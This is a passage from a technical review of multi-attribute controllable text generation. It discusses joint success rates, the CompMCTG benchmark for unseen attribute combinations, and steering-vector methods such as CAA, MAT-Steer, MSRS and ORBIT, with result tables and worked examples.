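The two ranges overlap for every system except latent search and PriorControl, so these are the only systems whose joint success on positive business news must have fallen. Both comparisons rely on copied rows. MacLaSa's joint success may have risen, because its gain in sentiment was larger than its loss in topic. The ranges for PPLM, Mix&Match and Tailor are so wide that the scores give almost no information about joint success.

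The ranges are narrow when one score is close to 100. ChatGPT's positive world news scored 99.9 for sentiment and 54.6 for topic, so between 54.5% and 54.6% of those texts have both attributes. MAGIC's share for the same combination could be anywhere from 53.5% to 69.7%.

### A retest under equal conditions

Lorandi and Belz did count the texts with both attributes right. They ran 12 systems with the same prompts and random seeds, and used three classifiers for sentiment and three for topic. A text counted only if at least two of the three classifiers detected the right attribute. The last column of the table is the product of the two separate shares.

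| System | Sentiment | Topic | Average | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriorControl | 85.5% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 87.6% | 55.7% | 71.6% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, with examples | 77.5% | 48.7% | 63.1% | 39.3% | 37.7% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 67.9% | 40.7% | 54.3% | 29.3% | 27.6% |
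| Falcon 40B, with examples | 63.7% | 37.9% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 24.1% |

Every average is more than 20 points above the share of texts that succeeded, while the product is within 2 points of that share in all six rows. The product is only a rule of thumb, because these figures pool all the combinations and a single combination could behave differently. For GeDi's positive business news, the estimated share of texts with both attributes would be about 29%.

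PPLM ranks near the top, but its score probably covers only the easiest topic. Lorandi and Belz had to match the four news topics to those each system offers, and science and technology was the only match they found for PPLM. They also report that every system did worst on business, whether the text had to be positive or negative. This agrees with the large losses on negative business news in the nine-system comparison and suggests that sentiment is only part of the problem.

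The retest also compared new single-attribute scores with the originally published ones. BOLT, DisCup and CAT-PAW are other systems that control one attribute at a time.

| System and attribute | Original | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| PriorControl, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| PriorControl, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
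| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores went down. The correlation between old and new scores was only 0.31. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published results may seriously misrepresent what the systems can do.

The worst case, however, looks like an error in the retest. The retest's appendix gives *DExperts* a control strength of $\alpha = 0$, at which the formula doesn't steer at all, so the score of 50.5 is what plain GPT-2 would get. Leaving that row out raises the correlation to 0.74. The original scores then look too high in several cases but not meaningless.

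Inflated scores in the original work may not be the only reason for PriorControl's low joint score in the retest. About 69% of the retest's prompts were openings from web pages, and less than 1% were the 35 short prompts used in the usual test. The appendix also lists a single set of weights for PriorControl (1:5:1), whereas its developers had tuned the weights for every combination. If the retest used that one setting throughout, it measured what a user would get without tuning, which is arguably more useful to know.

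### What a cleaner experiment would vary

A better experiment would vary skew and dependence separately. Four training sets would be enough, shown here for two topics with 2,500 articles each:

| Training set | Business: negative / positive | Sport: negative / positive | Negative overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1,250 / 1,250 | 1,250 / 1,250 | 50% |
| Skew only | 1,750 / 750 | 1,750 / 750 | 70% |
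| Dependence only | 1,750 / 750 | 750 / 1,750 | 50% |
| Both | 2,250 / 250 | 1,250 / 1,250 | 70% |

The most informative comparison is between the skew-only and dependence-only sets. Both have 750 positive business articles, so if a system writes positive business news less reliably after training on one set than on the other, a shortage of such articles can't be the reason.

People would have to label the sentiment of the articles, since a Yelp classifier could introduce errors into all four sets. The same team would train every system on every set several times and choose any weights using prompts that aren't in the final test. The judges would first have to show that they can recognize real examples of each combination, including positive world news.

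The main result would be the joint success rate, the share of texts with all the requested attributes, reported separately for each combination. Reliably detecting a five-point change in a rate near 50% requires about 1,600 texts per combination for each training set, nine times the 175 in the usual test.

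## Attribute combinations missing from the training data

The 7:3 training set still had 750 positive business articles. In *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) tested combinations with no training examples. Tailor's developers had tried this with only one combination. The paper's benchmark, CompMCTG, measures *compositional generalization*, the ability to combine attributes that a system has seen in training but never together.

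The benchmark uses four sets of reviews. The last column gives the number of combinations left for training in the two harder tests.

| Dataset | Aspects | Combinations | Training texts | Kept: half / fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fyelp | Sentiment, author's gender, tense, five types of restaurant | 40 | 70,000 | 20 / 5 |
| Amazon | Sentiment, six product topics | 12 | 120,000 | 6 / 6 |
| YELP | Sentiment, tense, singular or plural person | 8 | 24,000 | 4 / 2 |
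| Mixture | Sentiment; films, hotels, tablets or cars | 8 | 4,800 | 4 / 4 |

Every text in the full datasets has a label for every aspect, and every combination of attributes has the same number of texts. The attributes are therefore balanced and independent of each other until someone removes a combination.

The combinations are missing only from the data used to train the control system. The pretraining data for GPT-2 medium, the base model for all the trained systems, almost certainly included positive reviews of clothes. Cheerful world news would probably be a harder test.

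### Choosing what to remove

In the easiest test, the model trains on every attribute combination except one, and the test is repeated with each combination left out in turn. In the hardest test, the training data contains as few combinations as possible while still including every attribute value at least once.

The middle test removes half. A random half is often easy, because most pairs of attributes still occur somewhere in training. Zhong and colleagues therefore look for halves whose pairs differ as much as possible. For a set $C$ of combinations with $m$ aspects, the frequency of a pair of attributes is

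$$f_C(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of combinations in } C \text{ with both } a \text{ and } b}{|C|\; m(m-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs in the set. The *attribute compound divergence* between the training half and the test half is then

$$D = 1 - \sum_{a,b} f_{\text{train}}(a,b)^{\alpha}\, f_{\text{test}}(a,b)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Here are two ways to halve YELP's eight combinations:

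| Training half | Pairs found in both halves | D |
|---|---|---|
| positive singular past, positive plural present, negative singular present, negative plural past | 12 of 12 | 0 |
| positive singular past, negative singular past, positive plural past, positive singular present | 6 of 12 | 0.5 |

Each half has four combinations with three pairs each, so a pair that occurs once has a frequency of 1/12. In the first split, all twelve possible pairs occur once in each half, so the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. In the second split, only six pairs occur in both halves, so the sum is 6/12 and the divergence is 0.5. Its training half never pairs negative with plural, negative with present, or plural with present. No split of these eight combinations can have a higher divergence without dropping an attribute value from training.

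The second training half is also skewed, since three of its four combinations are positive. Its attributes depend on each other, because every negative text is singular and in the past tense. The test therefore includes the two milder problems, skew and dependence, as well as missing combinations.

On Fyelp, CTRL lost 5.65% of its accuracy on unseen combinations with the high-divergence halves and almost nothing with random halves. Both kinds leave the same amount of training data, so the loss depends on which combinations are missing.

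### Seen and unseen combinations

The table gives accuracy on seen combinations, then on unseen ones. Each score is an average over the aspects and then over the four datasets. Amazon and Mixture have only two aspects, so their half and fewest splits are the same.

| System | One missing | Half missing | Fewest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 41.1 → 40.6 | 42.3 → 39.6 | 43.1 → 40.2 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 → 42.1 | 57.2 → 41.5 | 58.0 → 40.9 |
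| Latent search (Distributional Lens) | 84.8 → 55.6 | 85.5 → 49.5 | 87.8 → 51.5 |
| PriorControl | 73.6 → 49.9 | 78.2 → 50.1 | 85.2 → 51.7 |
| CTRL | 78.9 → 75.1 | 77.8 → 70.0 | 77.9 → 65.9 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 83.8 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 69.8 | 79.9 → 57.6 |
| DCG | 79.7 → 76.7 | 78.4 → 67.7 | 78.9 → 59.3 |
| CatPrompt | 64.0 → 60.3 | 60.5 → 48.3 | 62.5 → 46.2 |

The last four systems train on all of a text's labels together. CTRL puts a code for each attribute in front of the text and trains GPT-2 medium itself. It takes only its method from the original CTRL, a much larger model. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) introduced DCG to handle unseen attribute combinations in dialogue. DCG generates prompt vectors from the attributes and uses an extra loss to keep the attributes separate. CatPrompt is a simple method related to Tailor.

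Random guessing would score 42.5 on Fyelp, 33.3 on Amazon, 50 on YELP and 37.5 on Mixture, or 40.8 on average. PPLM's scores are therefore what guessing would produce, even on combinations it had seen. Because it had no control to lose, PPLM ranks best on the benchmark's measure of generalization, the percentage of accuracy lost. Human raters gave its text about 1.1 out of 5 for fluency. These results may be partly due to the settings, since Zhong and colleagues used three updates per token, while the original sentiment experiments used ten.

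The ranking is more sensible if we count only accuracy above random guessing. When one attribute combination is missing from the training data, contrastive prefixes and DCG both keep 92% of that accuracy, CTRL keeps 90%, latent search 34% and FUDGE 7%.

FUDGE's collapse is probably due more to this version of it than to the method itself. Yang and Klein multiply the probabilities of separate attributes, but Zhong and colleagues gave FUDGE one classifier with a separate output for each combination. No training example belongs to a missing combination, so training can only lower that combination's output. However, *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) also found that a version of FUDGE did badly on unseen pairs of topic and length, while a jointly trained prefix model had little trouble with them.

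The classifiers that judge the texts are a strength of the benchmark. According to *Compositional Generalization for Multi-Label Text Classification* (2024), text classifiers often fail on combinations that were rare in their training data, but Zhong and colleagues trained theirs on equal numbers of examples of every combination. Some are still weak, with 70.7% accuracy for gender and 78.0% for restaurant type, which limits the scores on Fyelp. Human ratings of relevance agree with the main result. When one combination was missing from the training data, the rating for latent search fell from 4.10 to 2.55 out of 5, while the rating for CTRL fell only from 3.78 to 3.75.

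### Why joint training loses less

Latent search scores best on seen combinations, so weak control in general doesn't explain its trouble with unseen ones. Zhong and colleagues plotted its latent space after training on four of Mixture's eight combinations. The attributes' clouds overlapped in four places, one for each training combination. The other four combinations had essentially no overlap for the search to find.

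Leakage also gets worse. If positive clothing reviews are missing from the Amazon training data, every remaining clothing review is negative, compared with half of the reviews on other topics. PriorControl's scores suggest that it followed this kind of correlation. On Amazon's held-out combinations, it got the topic right 71.0% of the time but the sentiment only 25.8% of the time, far below chance.

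On Fyelp, removing one combination of 40 has a much smaller effect, because the examples for a restaurant type that loses one positive combination are only 57% negative. Consistent with this, latent search lost 9 points on Fyelp and 42 on Amazon. But it lost 32 points on YELP, where the imbalance is also fairly mild, so leakage can't be the whole explanation.

The leakage formula also shows how joint training helps. Here $u$ stands for business, $w$ stands for negativity, and both strengths are set to 1. If the texts are split equally among negative business, negative sport and positive sport, the separately built vectors are $u + 0.5w$ for business and $-w - 0.5u$ for positive sentiment. Their sum is only $0.5u - 0.5w$.

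A jointly trained system fits both effects to the same texts. It can isolate $u$ by comparing negative business news with negative sport, since they differ only in topic. Positive and negative sport differ only in sentiment, which gives $-w$. The sum, $u - w$, is the correct direction for positive business news, even though the training data has no examples of it. This result is exact only if the effects of the attributes are additive, and positive business writing may have features that neither attribute has alone.

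Joint training needs texts labelled for every attribute, which IMDb and AG News lack, and even such texts aren't always enough. When half the attribute combinations were missing from the training data, CatPrompt lost 12 points and finished only 7 points above random guessing.

### When too few combinations remain

The reasoning above doesn't hold for the hardest split. In one version, the training data consists of negative reviews of films, hotels and tablets, and positive reviews of cars. "Positive" and "car" always occur together, so the labels don't identify which features of a text belong to which attribute, however many reviews of these four kinds are added.

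*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) gives a related result for images. If a model represents each attribute as a separate vector and adds the vectors, two combinations per attribute are enough for it to generalize perfectly to all other combinations. In the hardest split, many attributes appear in only one combination.

Contrastive prefixes fell to 57.6 here and CTRL to 65.9. CTRL's sentiment accuracy on YELP was surprisingly high, at 81.9% after training on just two combinations, but its accuracy was 47.5% for person and 62.7% for tense. The sentiment result may be due to what GPT-2 had already learned about sentiment in pretraining.

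Latent search and PriorControl improved on *seen* combinations as the number of combinations shrank. Leakage probably explains this, since it helps whenever the request matches the training data.

The harder splits also leave less data. Fyelp has 68,250 training texts with one combination missing, 35,000 with half missing and 8,750 with five combinations kept. The benchmark therefore can't fully separate the effect of missing combinations from the effect of less data. The missing combinations may matter more, since *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found in an experiment with images that the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the size of the dataset.

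### Meta-MCTG: rehearsing recombination

Zhong and colleagues think that jointly trained systems overfit to the combinations they have seen. A system that has seen "positive, sport, past" but never "positive, sport, present" may treat the second request like the first and ignore the tense. Their remedy, Meta-MCTG, makes the system practise new combinations during training:

1. Draw a batch of training texts, for example some labelled "positive, sport, past" and some "negative, film, present".
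2. Compute an ordinary training step, but apply it only to a temporary copy of the control parameters.
3. Draw a second batch that recombines the same attributes, such as "positive, film, past" and "negative, sport, present". These also come from the training data.
4. Measure the copy's loss on the second batch.
5. Update the original parameters to reduce both losses.

If $\theta$ stands for the control parameters, $\eta$ for the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss, the total is

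$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, B_1) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\bigl(\theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, B_1);\; B_2\bigr)$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the two batches. The second term rewards steps that help with one set of combinations without hurting another.

Accuracy on unseen combinations rose in 17 of 18 comparisons with CTRL, contrastive prefixes and DCG. The average gain was only 0.9 points. The largest was 3.64 points, for CTRL on YELP with half the combinations missing (74.63 to 78.27).

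That is close to the noise, because Zhong and colleagues report the scores of the ordinary systems twice, and the two figures for the same system and test differ by up to 1.0 point. They also adjusted $\lambda$ according to the results, usually settling on 0.01. The gain for CTRL on YELP is probably real, but many of the other gains may not be. Meta-MCTG can't help at all in the hardest test, because too few combinations remain to form a second batch.

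### From LLaMA-2 to current models

The benchmark's 2024 results also include LLaMA-2 7B and a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which learned the task from five examples in the prompt. With one combination missing, LLaMA-2 fell from 62.6 to 40.8, the same score as guessing, and ChatGPT fell from 56.6 to 49.2.

These scores are a poor guide to what the models could write. The prompts used codes such as "cuisine-0" instead of words, so the models had to work out each code's meaning from the examples. All five examples had the requested combination if it was a seen one, but they were selected at random if it was unseen. When one combination was missing from the Amazon data, the requested topic appeared in only one of the 11 remaining combinations, so five examples with different combinations included that topic 45% of the time. Otherwise, no example showed what the topic code meant.

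However, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that open models generally struggled to combine skills shown in separate examples in a prompt. Examples of the single skills could even make the results worse. Training works better. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), smaller models got better at combining four or five language skills after training on texts that combined two or three.

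Bing and Shao tested newer models on CompMCTG, using their network that predicts the average latent vector for a combination. With one Fyelp combination missing, Llama 3.2 1B scored 81.7 on seen combinations and 76.1 on the unseen one. With half missing, it scored 69.5 on unseen combinations. The same method with GPT-2 medium scored only 61.5 and 59.5, below CTRL's 68.3 and 65.3, so much of the improvement probably comes from the larger model.

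They tested only one held-out combination, whereas CTRL's 68.3 is an average over all 40. The result from a single combination can be very misleading. On Amazon, where they held out positive clothing reviews, optimizing the vector against classifiers alone scored 99.4% for sentiment but 9.7% for topic. The sentiment classifier tended to label the degraded text positive, which was also the target sentiment.

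Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, tested instruction-following models on requirements that a program can check, such as language, length and capitalization. They trained one input vector for each of 15 requirements, then a separate vector that stands for "and". They trained the "and" vector only on pairs drawn from 11 of the requirements, leaving out the other four. The table gives the joint success rate for Qwen3-8B.

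| Method | Pairs of the 11 | Pairs with a held-out requirement | Triples of the 11 | Triples with a held-out requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Separately trained adapters, merged | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |
| Trained vectors with "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |

The held-out requirements are harder, so the drop in the second column need not be a failure on new combinations. Written instructions also drop by 19 points, and they involve no extra training that could have left a combination out. Two of the held-out requirements, German and title case, conflict because German capitalizes all nouns. The "and" vector lost only 14 points on the same pairs, so there is no sign that it did worse because the combinations were new.

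The merged adapters lost 37 points. They had never been trained on any pair, so novelty can't explain the difference between their two columns either. Merging seems to work tolerably for easy pairs but badly for hard ones. Language and length are also largely unrelated, so these tests don't show how a current model would handle a missing combination of attributes that are strongly correlated elsewhere, such as business and bad news.

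## Prompts and steering vectors in instruction-tuned models

Texts that are hard to read are usually formal, so a user who asks for a difficult but informal text wants a rare combination. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* tested such requests with ordinary prompts on chat models released no later than spring 2025, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Side effects of a plain request

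The models had to rewrite 64 texts from news articles, novels, screen synopses and Reddit posts. Simple formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each text came with 32 requests to change three of these attributes and keep the fourth the same.

The original text is then a point $z_0$ in a four-dimensional space, the requested result is $z^*$, and the actual rewrite is $\hat z$. The *steering error* is the distance $\lVert \hat z - z^* \rVert$. It has two sources. A rewrite can go too far or not far enough in the requested direction, which is *miscalibration*. It can also move in other directions, and the measure of these side effects is the off-target share of the movement:

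$$\frac{\lVert (\hat z - z_0)_{\perp} \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert} = \sin\theta$$

The numerator is the part of the actual change perpendicular to the requested change, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two changes. If a user asks for 0.4 more difficulty and no change in formality, and the rewrite increases both by 0.3, the off-target share is 0.71.

Llama 3.3 had the lowest median side effects of any model, at 0.718, which means its typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guessing. Larger models were better at judging how much to change, but their side effects were almost as large as small models'.

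Models did worse on requests that went against the correlation between difficulty and formality. Llama 3.3's error was 0.404 when it had to raise or lower both together, and 0.535 when it had to raise one and lower the other. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Similarly, in 2023, ChatGPT's writing became less relevant to the topic when it had to write positive world news. The formulas for difficulty and formality don't force the two to be correlated, since difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences and formality on parts of speech. But some of these combinations may still be awkward in English itself.

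Better prompts reduced Llama 3.1 8B's miscalibration but left large side effects. Generating four drafts and keeping the best lowered its error to 0.404, below GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single draft. So the model can write better versions but rarely does. Each doubling of the number of drafts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the same model for a low steering error, helped more. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, the mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. The off-target share rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, partly because the untrained model had returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and unchanged texts have no side effects. The table gives the off-target share for requests to change both attributes.

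| Request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both up or both down | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| One up, the other down | 0.330 | 0.317 |

The gap between easy requests and requests for rare combinations almost disappeared, but mainly because results on the easy requests got worse. Training made the model follow instructions more closely overall but did little to reduce side effects in the rare combinations.

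### Two vectors at 60 degrees

Steering vectors work on the hidden state $h$ instead of the prompt. The system adds the difference of means, $v$, at strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Many papers call this Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). The obvious way to control two attributes is to add their vectors, but the result depends on the angle between the vectors.

Suppose $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$. Both have length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Each vector alone pushes by 1 along its own direction and by 0.5 along the other's. The table shows the effect of using both.

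| How the system combines them | Push along $v_1$ | Push along $v_2$ | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Two-thirds of the sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| $v_1$ plus the part of $v_2$ at right angles to it | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

The sum overshoots by half because it includes the shared direction twice. *ORBIT* found a similar angle in Llama-3.2-3B, about 63 degrees (cosine 0.46), between the vectors for casual and empathetic tones. The vectors for concise and expert tones had a cosine of −0.45, so adding them at equal length produces only 55% of the intended shift along each vector.

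The last row of the table uses *orthogonal* (perpendicular) vectors, obtained by subtracting from $v_2$ its component along $v_1$, which leaves $(0, 0.87)$. The second vector then no longer changes the push on the first attribute, but the subtraction may remove part of what defines the second attribute. For example, casual and empathetic writing may both be warm, and an empathy vector works poorly without warmth. Used alone, the shortened vector gives only 75% of the original push along $v_2$.

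If the overlap comes from correlated training data, subtraction can do worse. In the earlier leakage example, the business vector was $u + 0.6w$ and the positive vector was $-w - 0.6u$, where $u$ stands for business and $w$ for negativity. Their plain sum, $0.4u - 0.4w$, is weak but points the right way. Making the positive vector orthogonal to the business vector before adding gives

$$(u + 0.6w) + (0.28u - 0.47w) = 1.28u + 0.13w$$

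which is strongly about business and slightly *negative*. Reversing the order gives text that is strongly positive and slightly less about business. Restoring the shortened vector to its original length helps, but the result, $1.6u - 0.4w$, still favors business four to one. The vectors are perpendicular in each case, yet the system has not recovered the separate directions for business and sentiment.

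### Steering the tone and topic of summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested difference-of-means vectors for steering the sentiment, topic, toxicity and readability of summaries. The 13 models they tested came from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, had up to 70 billion parameters, and summarized chat conversations, news and scientific papers. Each vector came from 100 pairs of texts written to differ mainly in the target attribute.

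Steering worked for every attribute except toxicity, which barely appeared until the strength reached about 2, when the text also began to degrade. Safety training probably explains this. The vectors generally didn't change the other measured attributes, as expected from well-matched pairs. However, steering Qwen 3 32B towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment didn't make them more toxic.

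Leakage could produce this asymmetry. Toxic text is nearly always negative, so even carefully chosen pairs of toxic and non-toxic text are likely to differ in sentiment, but negative text need not contain an insult. Safety training could also hide a small effect of the sentiment vector on toxicity, since even the toxicity vector had little effect on it at low strengths.

Prompting alone was a strong alternative to steering. News summaries from the smallest Llama model had an average sentiment of −0.08 on a scale from −1 to 1. A prompt for an optimistic summary raised it to 0.27, while steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, prompting was about as effective as steering and hardly affected quality. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality.

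Under strong steering, the models began to invent facts that suited the target, especially for sentiment, even before the text became repetitive. This matters for rare combinations of attributes, because a cheerful summary of bad news can score well on both sentiment and topic by being false. Braun and colleagues used only one vector at a time, so their results show side effects rather than joint control.

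### Gates and gradients

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, reduce conflicts by not applying every vector to every token. Their method, MAT-Steer, learns a vector $\theta_t$ and a *gate* $G_t$ for each attribute:

$$h' = h + \sum_t G_t(h)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(h) = \sigma(w_t h + b_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, and $w_t$ and $b_t$ are learned. In a question about how immigration has "harmed" the job market, the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the". MAT-Steer then rescales the hidden state to its original length.

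Training pulls the hidden states of bad answers towards the distribution of good answers' hidden states. It matches more than the averages, and it doesn't need paired good and bad answers to the same question. Three penalties limit conflict. One closes the gates on good answers, another encourages most gates to stay closed on bad answers, and the third is the squared cosine between each pair of vectors, which is 0.25 at 60 degrees and zero when the vectors are perpendicular.

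On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on a truthfulness test, from 48.1% to 57.6% on a toxicity test and from 51.8% to 60.3% on a social bias test. Fine-tuning on examples of good answers reached 54.0%, 55.5% and 57.3%. Each test measures only one attribute, so the scores don't show how many answers were truthful, harmless and unbiased at once. Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, and removing the penalty that keeps gates closed hurt results most. This suggests that choosing where to steer helps more than making the vectors perpendicular.

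K-Steering replaces the separate vectors with the gradient of its single classifier, a small neural network that gives each attribute a score $g_k(h)$. The step lowers the average score of the unwanted attributes and raises that of the wanted ones:

$$h' = h - \alpha \nabla_h \Bigl[\operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{avoid}} g_k(h) - \operatorname{mean}_{k \in \text{target}} g_k(h)\Bigr]$$

Because the network is non-linear, this gradient can change direction with the text. The direction for "expert" can therefore differ between a casual answer and a cautious one, whereas a fixed vector would be the same in both.

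K-Steering won nearly every comparison in its first tests, which were scored by another classifier that reads hidden states. When Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the generated text instead, it preferred K-Steering to CAA in 10 of 15 comparisons. With three attributes, it preferred K-Steering in only two of five, even though the hidden-state classifier had found the largest differences on these combinations. When both methods steered all layers, each won two of six comparisons and they tied in the other two.

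### Shared subspaces and rotation

Making vectors perpendicular discards what they share. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the shared content its own place. Their method, MSRS, divides part of the hidden space into *subspaces*, which are sets of directions:

1. Average the hidden states for each attribute and find the main directions of these averages. Enough of them to cover 60% of the total strength form the shared subspace.
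2. For each attribute in turn, remove everything in the shared subspace and in the subspaces of earlier attributes.
3. Take the main directions of what remains as that attribute's own subspace. A more complex attribute gets more directions.
4. Train a network to decide how strongly to steer along each direction for a given hidden state.

The order in step 2 matters because an attribute can't be assigned a direction already assigned to an earlier one. The training in step 4 can partly compensate for the order because it also adjusts the directions.

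The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The first two score columns show truthfulness and freedom from bias as percentages. The third shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, and the last rates refusal of unsafe requests from 0 to 1. ITI (inference-time intervention) is an older method that adds vectors to selected attention heads.

| Method | Truthful | Unbiased | Follows instructions | Refuses unsafe requests |
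|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45.6 | 60.8 | 12% | 0.49 |
| ITI | 54.3 | 61.2 | 23% | 0.28 |
| MAT-Steer | 49.7 | 62.2 | 14% | 0.42 |
| MSRS | 56.3 | 64.5 | 36% | 0.53 |

ITI shows the conflict clearly because it improved instruction following but made refusals worse. MSRS improved both. MAT-Steer gained only 4 points on truthfulness here. Nguyen and colleagues, who developed MAT-Steer, had measured three times that gain, but on a different Llama model.

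ORBIT keeps the steering from growing with the number of attributes. It builds a joint subspace from all the attributes' directions and splits each hidden state into $h_{\text{in}}$, the part inside that subspace, and $h_\perp$, the rest. It then rotates only $h_{\text{in}}$ and keeps its length:

$$h' = \lVert h_{\text{in}} \rVert \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert} + h_\perp, \qquad r = \sum_k \max(0, -h \cdot b_k)\, b_k$$

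Here $b_k$ is the unit vector for attribute $k$. Attribute $k$ contributes to the target direction $r$ only if the hidden state currently points away from $b_k$.

With the two vectors from the 60-degree example, suppose $h_{\text{in}}$ is $(-2, 0)$. Its dot products with $v_1$ and $v_2$ are $-2$ and $-1$, so it points away from both attributes, and $r = 2v_1 + v_2$. The rotation moves $h_{\text{in}}$ to $(1.89, 0.65)$, where the dot products are 1.89 and 1.51. Its length is still 2, so the overlap between the vectors can't cause the overshoot that it causes in a plain sum. An optional extra push, scaled by the same gates, strengthens the effect where the rotation alone is too weak.

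*ORBIT* compares the methods on five conversational tones and on five traits, including deception, humor and empathy. A language model graded each attribute from 0 to 10. The table gives the average scores for Llama-3.1-8B over all combinations.

| Attributes steered | Unsteered | CAA | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| Two tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
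| Three tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
| One trait | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Two traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| Three traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

For tones, the unsteered scores should be the same in every row, since each tone appears equally often whatever the number of attributes. They rise as tones are added, so the judge was apparently more lenient when it graded several at once. The gain over the unsteered model is therefore more informative than the score. ORBIT's gain for tones shrinks from 2.28 points with one tone to 0.49 with three. Its gain for traits grows slightly in this model but shrinks in the other two models the paper tests.

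K-Steering may have performed poorly because of its settings. On Qwen-2.5-7B, its tone scores differed from the unsteered scores by at most 0.03, which could mean that the automatic search chose a steering strength close to zero.

Even ORBIT often missed an attribute. With two traits in Llama-3.2-3B, 57% of the targeted attributes improved, compared with 17% for K-Steering. Rotation also can't remove another attribute that has leaked into a vector. With the leaky vectors for business and positive sentiment, the hidden state for a gloomy business article already points along the business vector, so only the positive gate opens. The rotation then turns the hidden state towards the positive vector, which also points away from business. Rotations at later layers may correct this, but they would have to use the same leaky vectors.

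### More vectors, weaker traits

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether perpendicular vectors produce independent behavior. They built vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral models. The vectors' directions depended on each other, and steering one trait consistently changed others. Making the vectors fully perpendicular did not eliminate these changes, and it could weaken the intended effect.

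One would expect this if the model's later layers link the traits. Making a vector perpendicular to extraversion in one layer removes the overlap there, but it doesn't change the associations that later layers learned in training. Those layers can still turn the altered hidden state into more sociable text.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, 2026) tested a wider range of attributes, using 36 vectors for writing preferences such as a formal tone, rhyme or archaic language. They first tuned each vector alone, choosing the strength that best expressed the trait while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100. They then combined two vectors in several ways. The trait scores in the table are averages over the two traits, out of 100.

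| Combination method | Qwen2.5-7B: traits | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: traits | Llama-3.1-8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made perpendicular, then added | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Added at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average of unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

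Compared with steering one trait at a time, trait scores fell by 16 to 40 points. The methods that add vectors at full strength also made the text incoherent. That is unsurprising, since a single vector had already taken each model close to the limit of 75. (When two traits had different best layers, the perpendicular method simply added each vector at its own layer, so that row is only a partial test of orthogonality.)

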